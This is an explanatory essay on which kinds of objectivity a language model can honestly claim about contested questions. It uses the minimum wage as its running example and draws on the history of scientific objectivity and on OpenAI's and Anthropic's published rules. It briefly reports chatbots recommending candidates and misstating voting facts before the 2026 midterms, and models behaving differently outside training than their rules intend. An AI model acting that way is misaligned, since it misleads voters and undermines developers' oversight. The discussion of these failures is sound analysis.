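# What kind of objectivity language models should claim when answering contested questions

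## Contested questions and three claims a model can make about its answers

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to what a person types. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. Some of the questions people ask them are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about the facts, values, or both.

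The content of a reply to a contested question is the facts, arguments and recommendations in it. The reply also has a self-presentation, which is whatever the model states or implies about the standing of its own answer. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) gives an example. In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, went through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which had once refused to discuss politics with him at all. This time it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could "help investigate candidates according to criteria you choose". That statement is about what kind of source ChatGPT is, not about any candidate, and it affects how Johnson would take everything that followed.

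A model can make at least three kinds of claim about its answer to a contested question. A neutrality claim is that the answer favours no side of the dispute. A perspectival claim is that the answer comes from a particular position, which the model or its developer states. A calibration claim is that the confidence the model expresses matches how often statements made with that confidence prove true. Which of these claims a model is entitled to make depends a good deal on what people are disagreeing about.

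### What the disagreement is about

People disagree about whether a higher minimum wage causes restaurant workers to lose their jobs. This is a factual question with an answer, even if nobody has measured it to everyone's satisfaction. They also disagree about whether it is fair to leave some workers worse off so that many others earn more, which is a question of values that more measurement would not settle. When OpenAI built a set of test prompts for *OpenAI's Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, it described its users' questions as ranging from "concrete factual questions to open-ended value discussions", but policy questions nearly always combine the two.

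People sometimes disagree about whether a question is really in dispute. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism may have met people on both sides, but the researchers who study the question agree that they don't. A model that presents the two sides as equally supported commits false balance. A model can also make the opposite mistake and declare a question closed while specialists are still arguing over it.

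### Should the minimum wage be raised?

This question is a useful running example because it involves every kind of disagreement just described. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and had not changed by January 2024, when the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office last updated *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*.

The empirical question is how raising the minimum wage affects jobs and incomes. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) estimates that the bill, which would raise the minimum in yearly steps to $17 by July 2029, would leave about 0.7 million more people jobless, or 0.4% of the workforce, and 0.4 million fewer in poverty. It acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. Many studies find little or no effect on employment, and many others find substantial losses.

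One way to compare the studies is by own-wage elasticity. This is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage, when a minimum-wage rise causes both. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered estimates from 88 studies and found a median of −0.13 among the 72 published in academic journals. At that value, a rise that lifts restaurant workers' average pay by 10% removes 1.3% of restaurant jobs. The group's total earnings change by roughly the wage gain multiplied by (1 + elasticity), so restaurant workers as a whole would keep about 87% of the gain they would have had with no job losses. Their total earnings would fall only if the elasticity were below −1.

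Other economists think the small estimates result from choices in the analysis. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reanalyzed two prominent publications that report little or no job loss. They kept the data sources and the basic method, which compares places that raised their minimum wage with places that did not in the years around each increase. They found significant job losses, which were larger in restaurants. Part of the difference arises because one of the earlier analyses measured employment as a share of each state's population, which tends to fall after an increase. If jobs and population both fall, the ratio can stay the same. The analysis shows job losses when population is held constant.

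Economists also disagree about what their literature contains. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, called this more puzzling than the disagreement among the studies themselves, and slides from the Hoover Institution (2022) include the complaint that economists "can't even agree on what we disagree about". According to UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026), which excerpts a *Financial Times* newsletter, most of the American studies that Neumark and Shirley assembled find that raising the minimum wage lowers employment. Dube and Zipperer drew partly on the same list of studies and call the effect modest. Both can be right, because Neumark and Shirley counted how many estimates were negative while Dube and Zipperer looked at their size, and an estimate of −0.13 is both negative and small. A chatbot that repeats only one of these summaries makes a defensible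 claim but leaves a one-sided impression.

The value part of the question is whose gains and losses count for more. People can disagree about this even if they accept the same numbers from budget analysts. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott's *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023) took the numbers to show that the benefits for workers "far outweigh the potential costs". An opinion piece on the same analysis, the Washington Examiner's *Four ways a $17 minimum wage would add insult to injury*, emphasized lower employment, higher prices, higher interest rates and larger deficits. Neither needed to dispute a figure. In the Congressional Budget Office's model, a higher minimum wage generally reduces the number of people in poverty but also reduces average family income, because business owners and consumers bear part of the cost and some workers lose their jobs. Whether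 that is an improvement depends on how much more a dollar should count when it goes to a poor family, a number economists call a welfare weight. Economists can run the calculation with any set of weights, but they can't determine from employment data which set to use.

### Three answers and what would make them honest

Here are three short replies to the question. The declared position and the percentages in them are only illustrations. The first makes a neutrality claim:

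> Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates. Supporters stress higher pay for most low-wage workers and less poverty. Opponents stress lost jobs, higher prices and the strain on small businesses. Which matters more is a question of values, and I am not taking a side on it.

The second makes a perspectival claim:

> Yes, I think so. In my answers, I tend to put the incomes of low-paid workers ahead of profits and prices, and I have done that here. Someone who cares most about the workers who would lose their jobs could accept the same evidence and say no.

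And the third makes a calibration claim:

> I am about 75% confident that a gradual rise to $17 would cost some jobs, and about 90% confident that low-wage workers as a group would still earn more in total. When I state these levels of confidence on economic questions, I am right at about those rates. I can't put a probability on whether the trade is worth making.

The neutrality claim is honest only if the answer favours no side, which the closing disclaimer does not ensure. A lean, meaning a measurable tendency to favour one side, can enter through the choice of arguments, their order, or the studies a model mentions. Even the short reply above is open to complaint, because it gives opponents three considerations and supporters two, and it omits lower staff turnover, which the Congressional Budget Office lists among the possible benefits to employers. Whether adding that point would make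 the reply neutral depends on the standard, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines.

The perspectival claim is correct only if the model has a real position and describes it accurately. A model that says "my answers tend to" is making a prediction, which anyone can check by asking it about rent control or sick pay in different words and on different days. If the answers are inconsistent, the model has no position to declare. When Brookings asked Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, each quiz question three times, the responses differed on 42.5% of the questions. If the answers are consistent but don't match the declared position, the model has misdescribed its position, as would a model that calls itself a centrist but reliably sides with one party.

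To show that a model is calibrated, someone has to collect many statements it made with 75% confidence and find that about 75% of them were true. The budget analysts make a similar kind of statement when they give a range with a two-thirds chance of containing the true effect. Claims about the minimum wage's effect on jobs are hard to check this way because nobody observes the jobs that would have existed without the rise. Economists have to estimate them, and they disagree about the estimates. A model's record will therefore come mostly from questions that were settled, such as next quarter's unemployment rate, and applying that record to an unsettled question requires a further argument.

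A model can also combine these claims in one answer. It could give calibrated odds on the job losses and then declare a perspective on whether to accept them. On a mixed question, this may be a more natural reply than any of the three above.

### Saying it and doing it

Self-presentation and behaviour vary independently. A model that reports the official estimates, gives Scott's verdict and the *Examiner*'s, and stops there may be perfectly even-handed without having claimed anything. (Readers may still hear a neutrality claim in the flat, encyclopedic tone, which is why the definition of self-presentation includes what a model implies.)

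The reverse also happens. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots of the 2025 generation. Asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all either gave both parties 50 or declined. Yet when the mainstream chatbots answered the quizzes, often after one or two further prompts, most scored left of centre. Forced-choice quizzes are a crude measure, and few people use chatbots that way, but the mismatch suggests that an even rating of the parties is weak evidence of how a chatbot will answer policy questions. Gemini refused every quiz question, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. That is also a claim about itself, and its refusal gives no evidence of whether the claim is true.

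### Where a model's tendencies come from

A model can favor one side without anyone intending it. In learning to predict what people wrote, it also learns which opinions they expressed most often. Brookings connects the leftward lean of mainstream chatbots to training text from Reddit and Wikipedia, but this explanation is hard to check because developers do not publish the full mixture. After this first stage of training, developers shape how the model answers, in stages called post-training. People or other AI models rate sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind rated higher. The model therefore learns the raters' tastes along with their judgments of quality.

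Developers also write rules for how models should behave and train models to follow them, but the training works imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its published rules, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

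After training ends, the system prompt and the user's own wording still influence a model's answers. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's first message. Johnson, for example, had told ChatGPT which Republicans he votes for and which he avoids. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, warned NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that reinforces a user's existing leanings.

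A model's perspective can change within a day, so a developer's description of it may quickly become outdated. In July 2025, Elon Musk disliked an answer from Grok, his company's chatbot, that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. By the next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings thinks further training was the most likely cause of Grok's shifts, though an edited system prompt could have the same effect.

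### How many people are asking

In a February survey of 5,119 US adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Among all adults, 42% used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news, and 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Good figures on scientific questions in general are scarce. The closest are on health, where a later Pew report (2026) found that 34% of Americans use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related purposes.

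Politics makes up a small share of conversations with language models. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%, mostly practical requests for information or drafting and seldom statements of opinion. The dataset is not a representative sample of users. Gallup found that 7% of US adults rely on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and 57% never use it for that, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). Still, caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reported that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, which is enough to matter in a close race.

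The kinds of questions people ask chatbots may matter more than how many people ask them. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% across its markets, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those users had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was. They are asking the model whom to believe, so they are relying partly on its standing as a judge.

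AI companies have said publicly how their models should answer political questions. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises to monitor ChatGPT's responses to keep them "politically neutral". In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic pledges that people who ask Claude about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". Shortly before the November midterms, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

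## How the ideal of objectivity in science has changed

Scientists promised to keep themselves out of their results long before AI companies promised neutral chatbots. What scientists meant by this changed over time, and each version prevented one kind of error but allowed another. The best-known history of these changes is *Objectivity* (2007), by Lorraine Daston of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science and Peter Galison of Harvard. *Objectivity* dates the modern idea to the mid-nineteenth century and compares it with an older alternative and a newer one. Daston and Galison published an early version of the argument in an essay, *The Image of Objectivity* (1992).

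Their evidence comes from scientific atlases. An atlas is a book of pictures of a field's basic objects, such as skeletons, crystals, clouds or the tracks of subatomic particles. Medical students use one to learn what a normal liver looks like, and experienced doctors go back to it to refresh their memory. Since no two livers are the same, whoever makes the atlas has to decide which one to show and how much to tidy up the picture.

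### The mended skeleton

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, then checked the position of its hips, chest and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. To get the proportions right, Albinus set up two grids, one ten times as far from the skeleton as the other. His artist then drew what he saw square by square.

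The finished picture is a corrected version of the skeleton Albinus measured. He had chosen a male skeleton of middle height, without deformity, but still found it imperfect, so "those things which were less perfect, were mended in the figure". He saw no conflict between measuring exactly and mending, because his subject was the human skeleton in general, which the bones in front of him only approximated.

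The ideal that Daston and Galison call truth-to-nature was meant to keep scientists from mistaking a chance feature for a general one. Goethe, who sketched an archetypal plant that matched no actual species, warned that a single observation depends on the observer's mood, the light, the weather and "a thousand other circumstances". He thought only someone who had studied a long series of specimens could see past these influences, so he regarded judgment as a protection against subjectivity.

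An idealized image also reflected the taste and theories of whoever idealized it. Albinus assumed that a perfect skeleton was male. His follower Samuel Soemmerring constructed an ideal female skeleton, which Daston and Galison call "ideology-laden". In a talk, *Epistemic Virtues* (2019), Galison explains that people could accept one Goethe or one Albinus drawing what lay behind appearances. By the nineteenth century, however, a great many scientists were doing so, and their ideal hearts and skulls contradicted one another.

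### Drawing what you know to be false

In the 1850s Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig, published drawings of crystals he had grown from blood and other bodily fluids. His microscope put a false yellow tint at the edge of the view, and a crystal could distort the appearance of another behind it. Funke knew about these distortions but drew what he saw. According to *Scientific Forms of Sight* (Galison, 2014), he insisted on including "even the deceptions". Goethe would have found this absurd, since the purpose of a scientific drawing had been to get past such distortions.

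This is mechanical objectivity, the ideal of recording nature by instrument or fixed procedure, with human judgment held back. Scientists could pursue it without a camera. Funke worked by hand, and others traced leaves or pressed them in ink. But photography suited the ideal very well. In a 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs, the German researcher Erwin Christeller left the torn edges of his tissue samples in the pictures as proof that he had not touched anything up. He advised other anatomists to send their specimens straight to the publisher for "purely mechanical" reproduction. His own method evidently still required a good deal of judgment, since he continuously supervised his photographers and engravers, gave them detailed instructions and lent them his own instruments.

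More than any other error, these scientists feared seeing what they expected to see. In his chapter in Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), Galison quotes the physiologist Rudolf Virchow, who told a scientific congress in 1877 that he had worked for thirty years to rid himself of subjective views, but that every year he found more of them where he had thought himself objective.

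A quarrel at the 1906 Nobel ceremony shows that the fear was reasonable. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the prize for their work on the nervous system. Golgi believed that the brain was a single connected net, and he showed pictures that he said were prepared from nature but simplified. Cajal, who thought that the brain was made of almost independent cells, was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat. Later research supported Cajal, which meant that Golgi had altered his pictures to fit a mistaken theory.

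Mechanical objectivity had its own weaknesses. Faults in the instrument appeared in the record along with the object, and a doctor could not tell from an exact picture of one skull whether a shadow in a different skull was a tumour. Rudolf Grashey, who published an atlas of normal X-rays in 1905, tried to solve the second problem by including striking but harmless variations, which he compared to wanted posters. But no collection of individual cases could cover everything normal, so readers had to make the judgment the author had given up and decide for themselves which class a new case belonged to.

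People who did not know how X-rays were made also trusted them too much. Around 1900, American surgeons worried that patients would use X-rays against them in malpractice suits. Moving the tube or the plate could exaggerate a deformity, and a jury might take the image as plain fact. "Usefulness and infallibility are not identical," one doctor complained. Such a jury would be assuming that the image was neutral because it was an X-ray, as a reader may assume that a chatbot is neutral because its tone is even.

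### Judgment returns as a skill

During the twentieth century, some scientists concluded that showing everything in an image was misleading. The preface to a 1941 atlas of electroencephalograms (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) promised to train the reader's eye to make diagnoses "from subjective criteria". It said that measurements were useful but that a specialist's most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye". In the 1960s, the radiologists Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer altered the images in their atlas of the skull, arguing that a picture of everything just as it appeared could leave a critical lesion invisible against its background. Robert Howard and his colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic fields, removed distortions produced by their instruments and acknowledged that this required some "subjectivity".

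Daston and Galison call this ideal trained judgment. It resembles truth-to-nature because in both cases someone changes the picture, but Schwartz and Golthamer wanted to show the tumour in a particular skull, whereas Albinus wanted to show an ideal skull. Truth-to-nature also called for exceptional talent like Goethe's, while ordinary people could learn trained judgment. A course of several weeks could teach someone to tell one kind of seizure from another on an electroencephalogram.

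Trained judgment prevents people from mistaking a fault in the machine for a feature of the world, or from missing a real feature in a cluttered image. But experts who trained the same way can make the same mistakes. Readers of a corrected image cannot see what the expert removed. They can ask a second expert, but if both learned from the same atlas, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

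### How far the story holds

The later ideals did not abolish the earlier ones. Field guides to birds and plants still show an ideal member of each species because people need that to identify one, according to a review of the 2007 book in American Scientist (2008). The later ideals also had precedents. In 1774 the British anatomist William Hunter was already defending "the simple portrait" of an individual specimen, though he preferred it partly for its elegance and did not particularly distrust his own judgment. In 1902 Johannes Sabotta, a German anatomist, cut up enlarged photographs of two or three tissue samples and fitted the pieces together so that his draughtsman would have no room for "subjective alterations". He made a composite, as Albinus had, but used methods like Christeller's. Daston and Galison acknowledge in their essay that even their sequence of early atlases shows a tendency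 rather than sharply divided periods.

A more serious criticism concerns what Daston and Galison left out. American Scientist praised the book highly but pointed out that scientists also pursued objectivity through statistics, which other historians have found to be just as important as images. It also noted that the book does not cite Rebecca Herzig's history of scientists who sacrificed their health for their research, which covers some of the same ground. The choice of sources is also a problem. Daston and Galison chose atlases partly because they show a sharp conflict between characterizing nature and refusing to interpret it. Scientists who worked mainly with equations or tables may have worried less about this conflict.

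This history is mainly about pictures, whereas language models mostly produce sentences. Galison later extended it to journalism, which is a closer comparison. He discusses the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 contrasted two things a newspaper might print about a man named John Smith. A clerk's record shows that Smith is bankrupt, but the story of why he failed "can be told in a hundred different ways", and no discipline gives a reporter the authority to choose among them. A chatbot that reports the current minimum wage is likewise repeating a record, but when it explains who would gain from raising the wage, it is choosing among possible accounts, as a reporter does when explaining Smith's failure.

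### Speaking from no particular place

*Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (Daston, 1992) traces the history of another ideal, aperspectival objectivity, which removes the differences between observers so that it no longer matters who made the observation. This differs from mechanical objectivity, which restrains everyone's habit of interpreting.

The ideal of setting aside one's own position came from moral philosophy and the theory of taste. David Hume advised critics to forget whether they were friends or enemies of an author. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that people could compare their own interests fairly with a stranger's only from the position of a third person with no particular connection to either. Scientists of that period had little use for this ideal because they wanted to know who had made an observation and how good an observer that person was, which they learned through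 years of letters. By the middle of the nineteenth century, results were reaching people who had never heard of the observer, through international journals and large laboratories, so it became important that anyone could have produced them.

The main loss was skill that could not be put into words. A good physician, for example, could learn a great deal from a patient's pulse but could not describe the sensation. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey therefore preferred instruments that drew the pulse as a curve. Astronomers also stopped reporting that the telescope had wobbled or that they had a cold, even though these details helped readers judge the result. In extreme cases, Daston argues, scientists gave up deeper or more accurate knowledge for knowledge they could pass on.

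Hume wanted a critic who could take up many points of view. Smith's impartial spectator begins that way but ends at a standpoint above all of them. A developer could train a chatbot towards either ideal, teaching it to state each side of the minimum-wage debate in terms that side would recognize, or to speak as if from no side. Success at the first would not prove success at the second.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the second aim its best-known name in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). For Nagel, a view is more objective the less it relies on a person's position and makeup, or on the kind of creature that person is. People become more objective by noticing that how things look to them depends partly on their viewpoint, and then forming a wider picture that includes themselves and that viewpoint. They can then repeat the process with the new picture.

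Nagel was equally interested in the limits of stepping back. Nobody can do it completely, because whoever steps back still has a particular mind. A more detached view also leaves out some real things, the main example being what an experience is like for the person who has it. So a more detached view is not always better, and Nagel thought people had to live with both kinds of view even when they could not reconcile them. Even the most detached view can include the budget analysts' estimate of how many more people would be jobless, but it makes it harder to see how bad it is to be one of those people, which is a large part of what voters are arguing about.

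In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that fixed rules appeal most to experts whose authority is weak. French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had secure positions, made calculations but felt free to use their discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and waterways against railroads, power companies and rival government agencies, so it adopted increasingly uniform rules for adding up costs and benefits.

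Daston and Galison's atlas makers adopted strict procedures because they distrusted themselves, whereas Porter's engineers were responding to distrust from other people. If Porter is right, when an organization adopts a rule, that is good evidence that it was under pressure but no evidence that the rule gives accurate results. AI companies have little standing as authorities on politics, so they have an obvious reason to offer the public a written standard or a test score in place of their own judgment.

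### Eight things "objective" can mean

Daston and Galison compared objectivity to an "improvised contraption" of mismatched parts. The journalist Vauhini Vara quoted the comparison in an article for *The Atlantic* about OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025). In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas separates objectivity into eight things people could check before trusting a result. She starts from the observation that calling a result objective is a way of telling other people to trust it.

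| Sense | What to check | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | Can people reliably use the result to do something else, as microscope makers use electrons? | The intervention may not work a second time |
| Convergent | Do independent methods give the same result? | The methods may share a hidden source of error |
| Detached | Has the investigator kept wishes from taking the place of evidence? | Honest mistakes and faulty instruments remain |
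| Value-free | Has the investigator kept all values out of the reasoning? | Values that guide necessary choices go into hiding |
| Value-neutral | Does the account take a balanced position across the range of values? | Some values, such as racist ones, do not deserve a place in the balance |
| Procedural | Would anyone who followed the procedure get the same outcome? | The procedure can have values built into it |
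| Concordant | Do competent observers agree when someone simply asks them? | They may share an illusion or a bias |
| Interactive | Do people agree after open argument and criticism? | The result depends on who takes part |

Each of these comes in degrees, and having one does not guarantee another. For example, both reviews of the minimum-wage studies are procedurally objective, because anyone who repeated either review's method would get the same number, but they did not lead economists to agree. Douglas thinks mechanical objectivity itself combines following rules, restraining one's wishes, and expecting this to make results more reliable.

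Douglas rejects only the value-free ideal outright. Investigators have to make value judgments, such as which mistakes would be worse, and pretending otherwise prevents other people from examining those judgments. She would let values guide such choices as long as they do not replace evidence. This gives some support to the perspectival claim, since a chatbot can state its priorities without distorting the facts. The neutrality claim corresponds to her value-neutral sense of objectivity, which she considers useful in legitimate disputes, such as those that weigh industrial jobs against the health of people who live near the factories. None of her senses is specifically about calibration. Someone could be objective in several of them and still be far too confident, and checking for that requires a scored record of the kind that forecasters keep.

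### From atlases to algorithms

The sociologist Angèle Christin applied the three ideals to computers in *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016). She argues that today's disputes over whether to trust a machine or a human expert make more sense as part of this longer history. Defenders of algorithms often sound like Christeller. In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, Galison describes a 1996 review in which two University of Minnesota psychologists compared predictions made by formula with those of professionals using their judgment, on matters from psychiatry to criminal sentencing. The formula did as well or better in 128 of 136 studies, and the psychologists concluded that it was immoral to keep relying on the professionals.

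Galison replies with examples from the atlases. For decades, trained people sorted the spectra of stars and read electroencephalograms better than any available procedure. These examples show that mechanical rules are not always more accurate, but they don't overturn the findings of the 128 studies, and computers have since improved at many such tasks. His stronger objection is that a sentencing formula may be accurate and still use a home address as a stand-in for race, or be a trade secret that a defendant cannot challenge. Accuracy is only one of the things people want from a judgment. The studies could measure it because they had outcomes to compare with the predictions, but there is no such outcome for the question of whether a poor family's dollar should count for more.

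Machine learning makes the old categories harder to apply. A fixed formula follows written rules, but a neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and language models, learns from examples, which is closer to how a student acquires a trained eye. Many of the examples contain human judgments. Malevé (2021), in *Algorithms of Vision*, points out that computer vision largely depends on images that human annotators labelled at very high speed. A program that learns from those labels consistently reproduces the annotators' hurried decisions.

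Astronomers ran into another difficulty when they trained networks to sort galaxies. The networks handled huge numbers of images and matched the experts where experts had checked, but the astronomers could not ask them how they reached their results. In a 2019 talk, Galison used this as an example of methods becoming more capable and harder to understand at the same time. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, who was in the audience, was surprised that anyone thought people were easier to question. He said that people also make up a story about how they decided, and that it often has nothing to do with what happened. Galison agreed but thought that asking a person could sometimes get further.

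*Trained Judgements* (Anichini and Kotras, 2024) examines what happens when AI enters professions that already rely on trained visual judgement. It compares radiology with prehistoric archaeology and looks at the tensions between the technology's "scripts", meaning its built-in assumptions about how people will work with it, and each profession's existing standards of knowledge. The comparison is useful because doctors can often check a scan against surgery or a later scan, while archaeologists cannot go back and observe the past. On most contested questions, chatbot users also have no direct way to check the answer. Archaeologists' standards are still changing. *Seeing is Believing*, based on several years of fieldwork, finds that they are developing a further form of objectivity around 3D models that viewers can handle and move through.

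### Why a language model is not a camera

Marey hoped that his instruments would record nature in the "language of the phenomena themselves". Chatbots have some of the same appeal, since nobody with a career or a party membership is writing the answer, but the comparison fails because the two devices get their information differently. Light travels from tissue to a photographic plate, so different tissue would have left a different image. People can even trace the causes of errors. Funke knew that the yellow edge came from his lens, and anyone he told could ignore it.

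A language model learns what happens in restaurants only from what people write, so a wave of articles about lost restaurant jobs could change its answers even if no jobs had disappeared. When nobody intervenes in a photograph of tissue, the image depends only on the tissue and the lens, but a language model that skipped every stage of training after pretraining would still reflect the opinions of the people who wrote its training text.

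A model can still be a reasonably good instrument for some purposes. The claim "Economists have published both kinds of result" is about texts, and a model has a much more direct connection to texts than to labour markets. Chatbots that search the web can also look up current statistics, which leaves fewer steps between the data and the answer, although they still have to select which documents to use. Developers can also train a model on results that are easy to check, such as whether a computer program runs or crashes, but contested questions rarely have such results.

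Developers often use people's ratings of answers instead, which makes trained judgment a doubtful comparison too. Students learned to read electroencephalograms from known cases, so their readings could be checked against the patient's condition. People who rate a chatbot's answers on the minimum wage know its true effect on jobs no better than economists do, so they can reward only what looks to them like a good answer. Of the three ideals, this is closest to that of Albinus, who altered his drawing to fit his idea of a good skeleton. He explained in his preface what he had corrected and why. The rules that AI companies publish give part of such an explanation, but they do not record what thousands of ratings changed.

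Scientists who cannot avoid assumptions have found ways to test how much those assumptions matter. The Event Horizon Telescope, a collaboration that makes images of black holes, works with data so sparse that researchers must assume something about the object to produce any image. If they assume too much, they will see what they expected whether or not it is there. Galison describes how the collaboration divided its imaging specialists into groups that worked in secret from one another and then compared their images. The collaboration also varied the assumptions to see whether the image changed. Developers could vary a model's training text or its raters in the same way and see which of its answers on the minimum wage stayed the same. Comparing answers from several companies' chatbots is a weaker test, because the chatbots have learned from much of the same text.

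## The case for claiming neutrality

A newspaper can have a political slant because readers who dislike it can buy a different paper. But a popular chatbot answers people of every political view, usually with the same model. A restaurant owner who thinks a higher minimum wage would ruin the business and a waiter who thinks it is long overdue may both ask the same chatbot, and neither chose it for its politics.

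### One adviser for people who disagree

If a million people each ask a friend whether to support a higher minimum wage, the friends will lean in different directions, and much of their influence will cancel out. If they all ask one chatbot that leans slightly, it will nudge them all the same way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, refers to AI systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which politically biased models influenced users' opinions and decisions. A lean too slight for any single user to notice could therefore have a larger total effect than a columnist's open advocacy.

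OpenAI also argues that forming opinions is a core part of being an autonomous person, and writes that the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it adds that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Nobody elected OpenAI to do that, and even people who share its politics can accept this argument, since another company might take the opposite side.

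Judges, civil servants and mediators serve people who disagree, and they mostly keep their political opinions to themselves at work. A civil servant who campaigned against a higher minimum wage would have trouble convincing the next minister, elected on a promise to raise it, that the department's figures were honest. A mediator between a restaurant chain and its staff cannot impose a deal, and becomes useless once either side suspects favouritism. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model's position with all three jobs.

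Keeping their opinions private is only part of why people trust these professionals, though. Judges have to give reasons, step aside when they have a personal interest, and accept that a higher court may overrule them. A chatbot user who suspects a slanted answer has no similar way to appeal it. People also know that judges have political opinions. A judge who stays silent about them is promising to set them aside, which is more modest than claiming to have none.

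### What the developers' rules require

The instruction to "assume an objective point of view" goes back to the first version of OpenAI's rules in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it among the original defaults, along with "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By October 2025, OpenAI had relaxed the second default, so that a model should make a real attempt to persuade a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind".

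Under the 2025 version, a model answering factual questions should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, since a policy might be much more popular with voters than with the economists who study it, and OpenAI doesn't explain which should count for more.

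OpenAI illustrates the rule with a sample answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", the closest of its examples to the minimum-wage question. The answer gives each side a paragraph and ends by noting that the decision involves values as well as economics. It is a decent answer, but it states without attribution that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, while it presents the main economic harms, less investment and slower growth, as claims made by "opponents". A critic of higher taxes could fairly object to this difference, even though OpenAI chose the answer to demonstrate balance.

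Users, and businesses that build products on the model, can also override the rule with an explicit instruction, because OpenAI gave it only "user" authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model firmly says no. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know about the instruction. Its rules are stricter where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, where outside customization must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A neutrality claim that is true of ChatGPT may therefore be false of another company's product that runs on the same model.

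On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI regrouped the rules under five values. Faithfulness to what people intend is the foundation, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and taking care. Objectivity remained one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This clarifies the old rule more than it changes it, because defaults with "user" authority already gave way only to explicit instructions. Under the clarified rule, a chatbot that remembers that Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter, prefers Republicans should not tilt its account of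 the minimum wage to suit him.

The August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec dropped the chapter heading "Seek the truth together", under which the objectivity rule appeared in 2025, as a side-by-side comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) shows. Losing a heading need not change how a model behaves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". One passage he quotes states the argument from autonomy more sharply than before, saying that a model takes agency away from people if it "privately decides" their true wishes, or society's future, on their behalf.

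Anthropic reaches similar conclusions in the even-handedness passage of its constitution. By default, it wants Claude to engage respectfully with a wide range of views, give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded wording, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Claude should also be able to make the best case for a position in terms that its supporters would recognize. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly rather than offer false balance, even when some people will dislike it.

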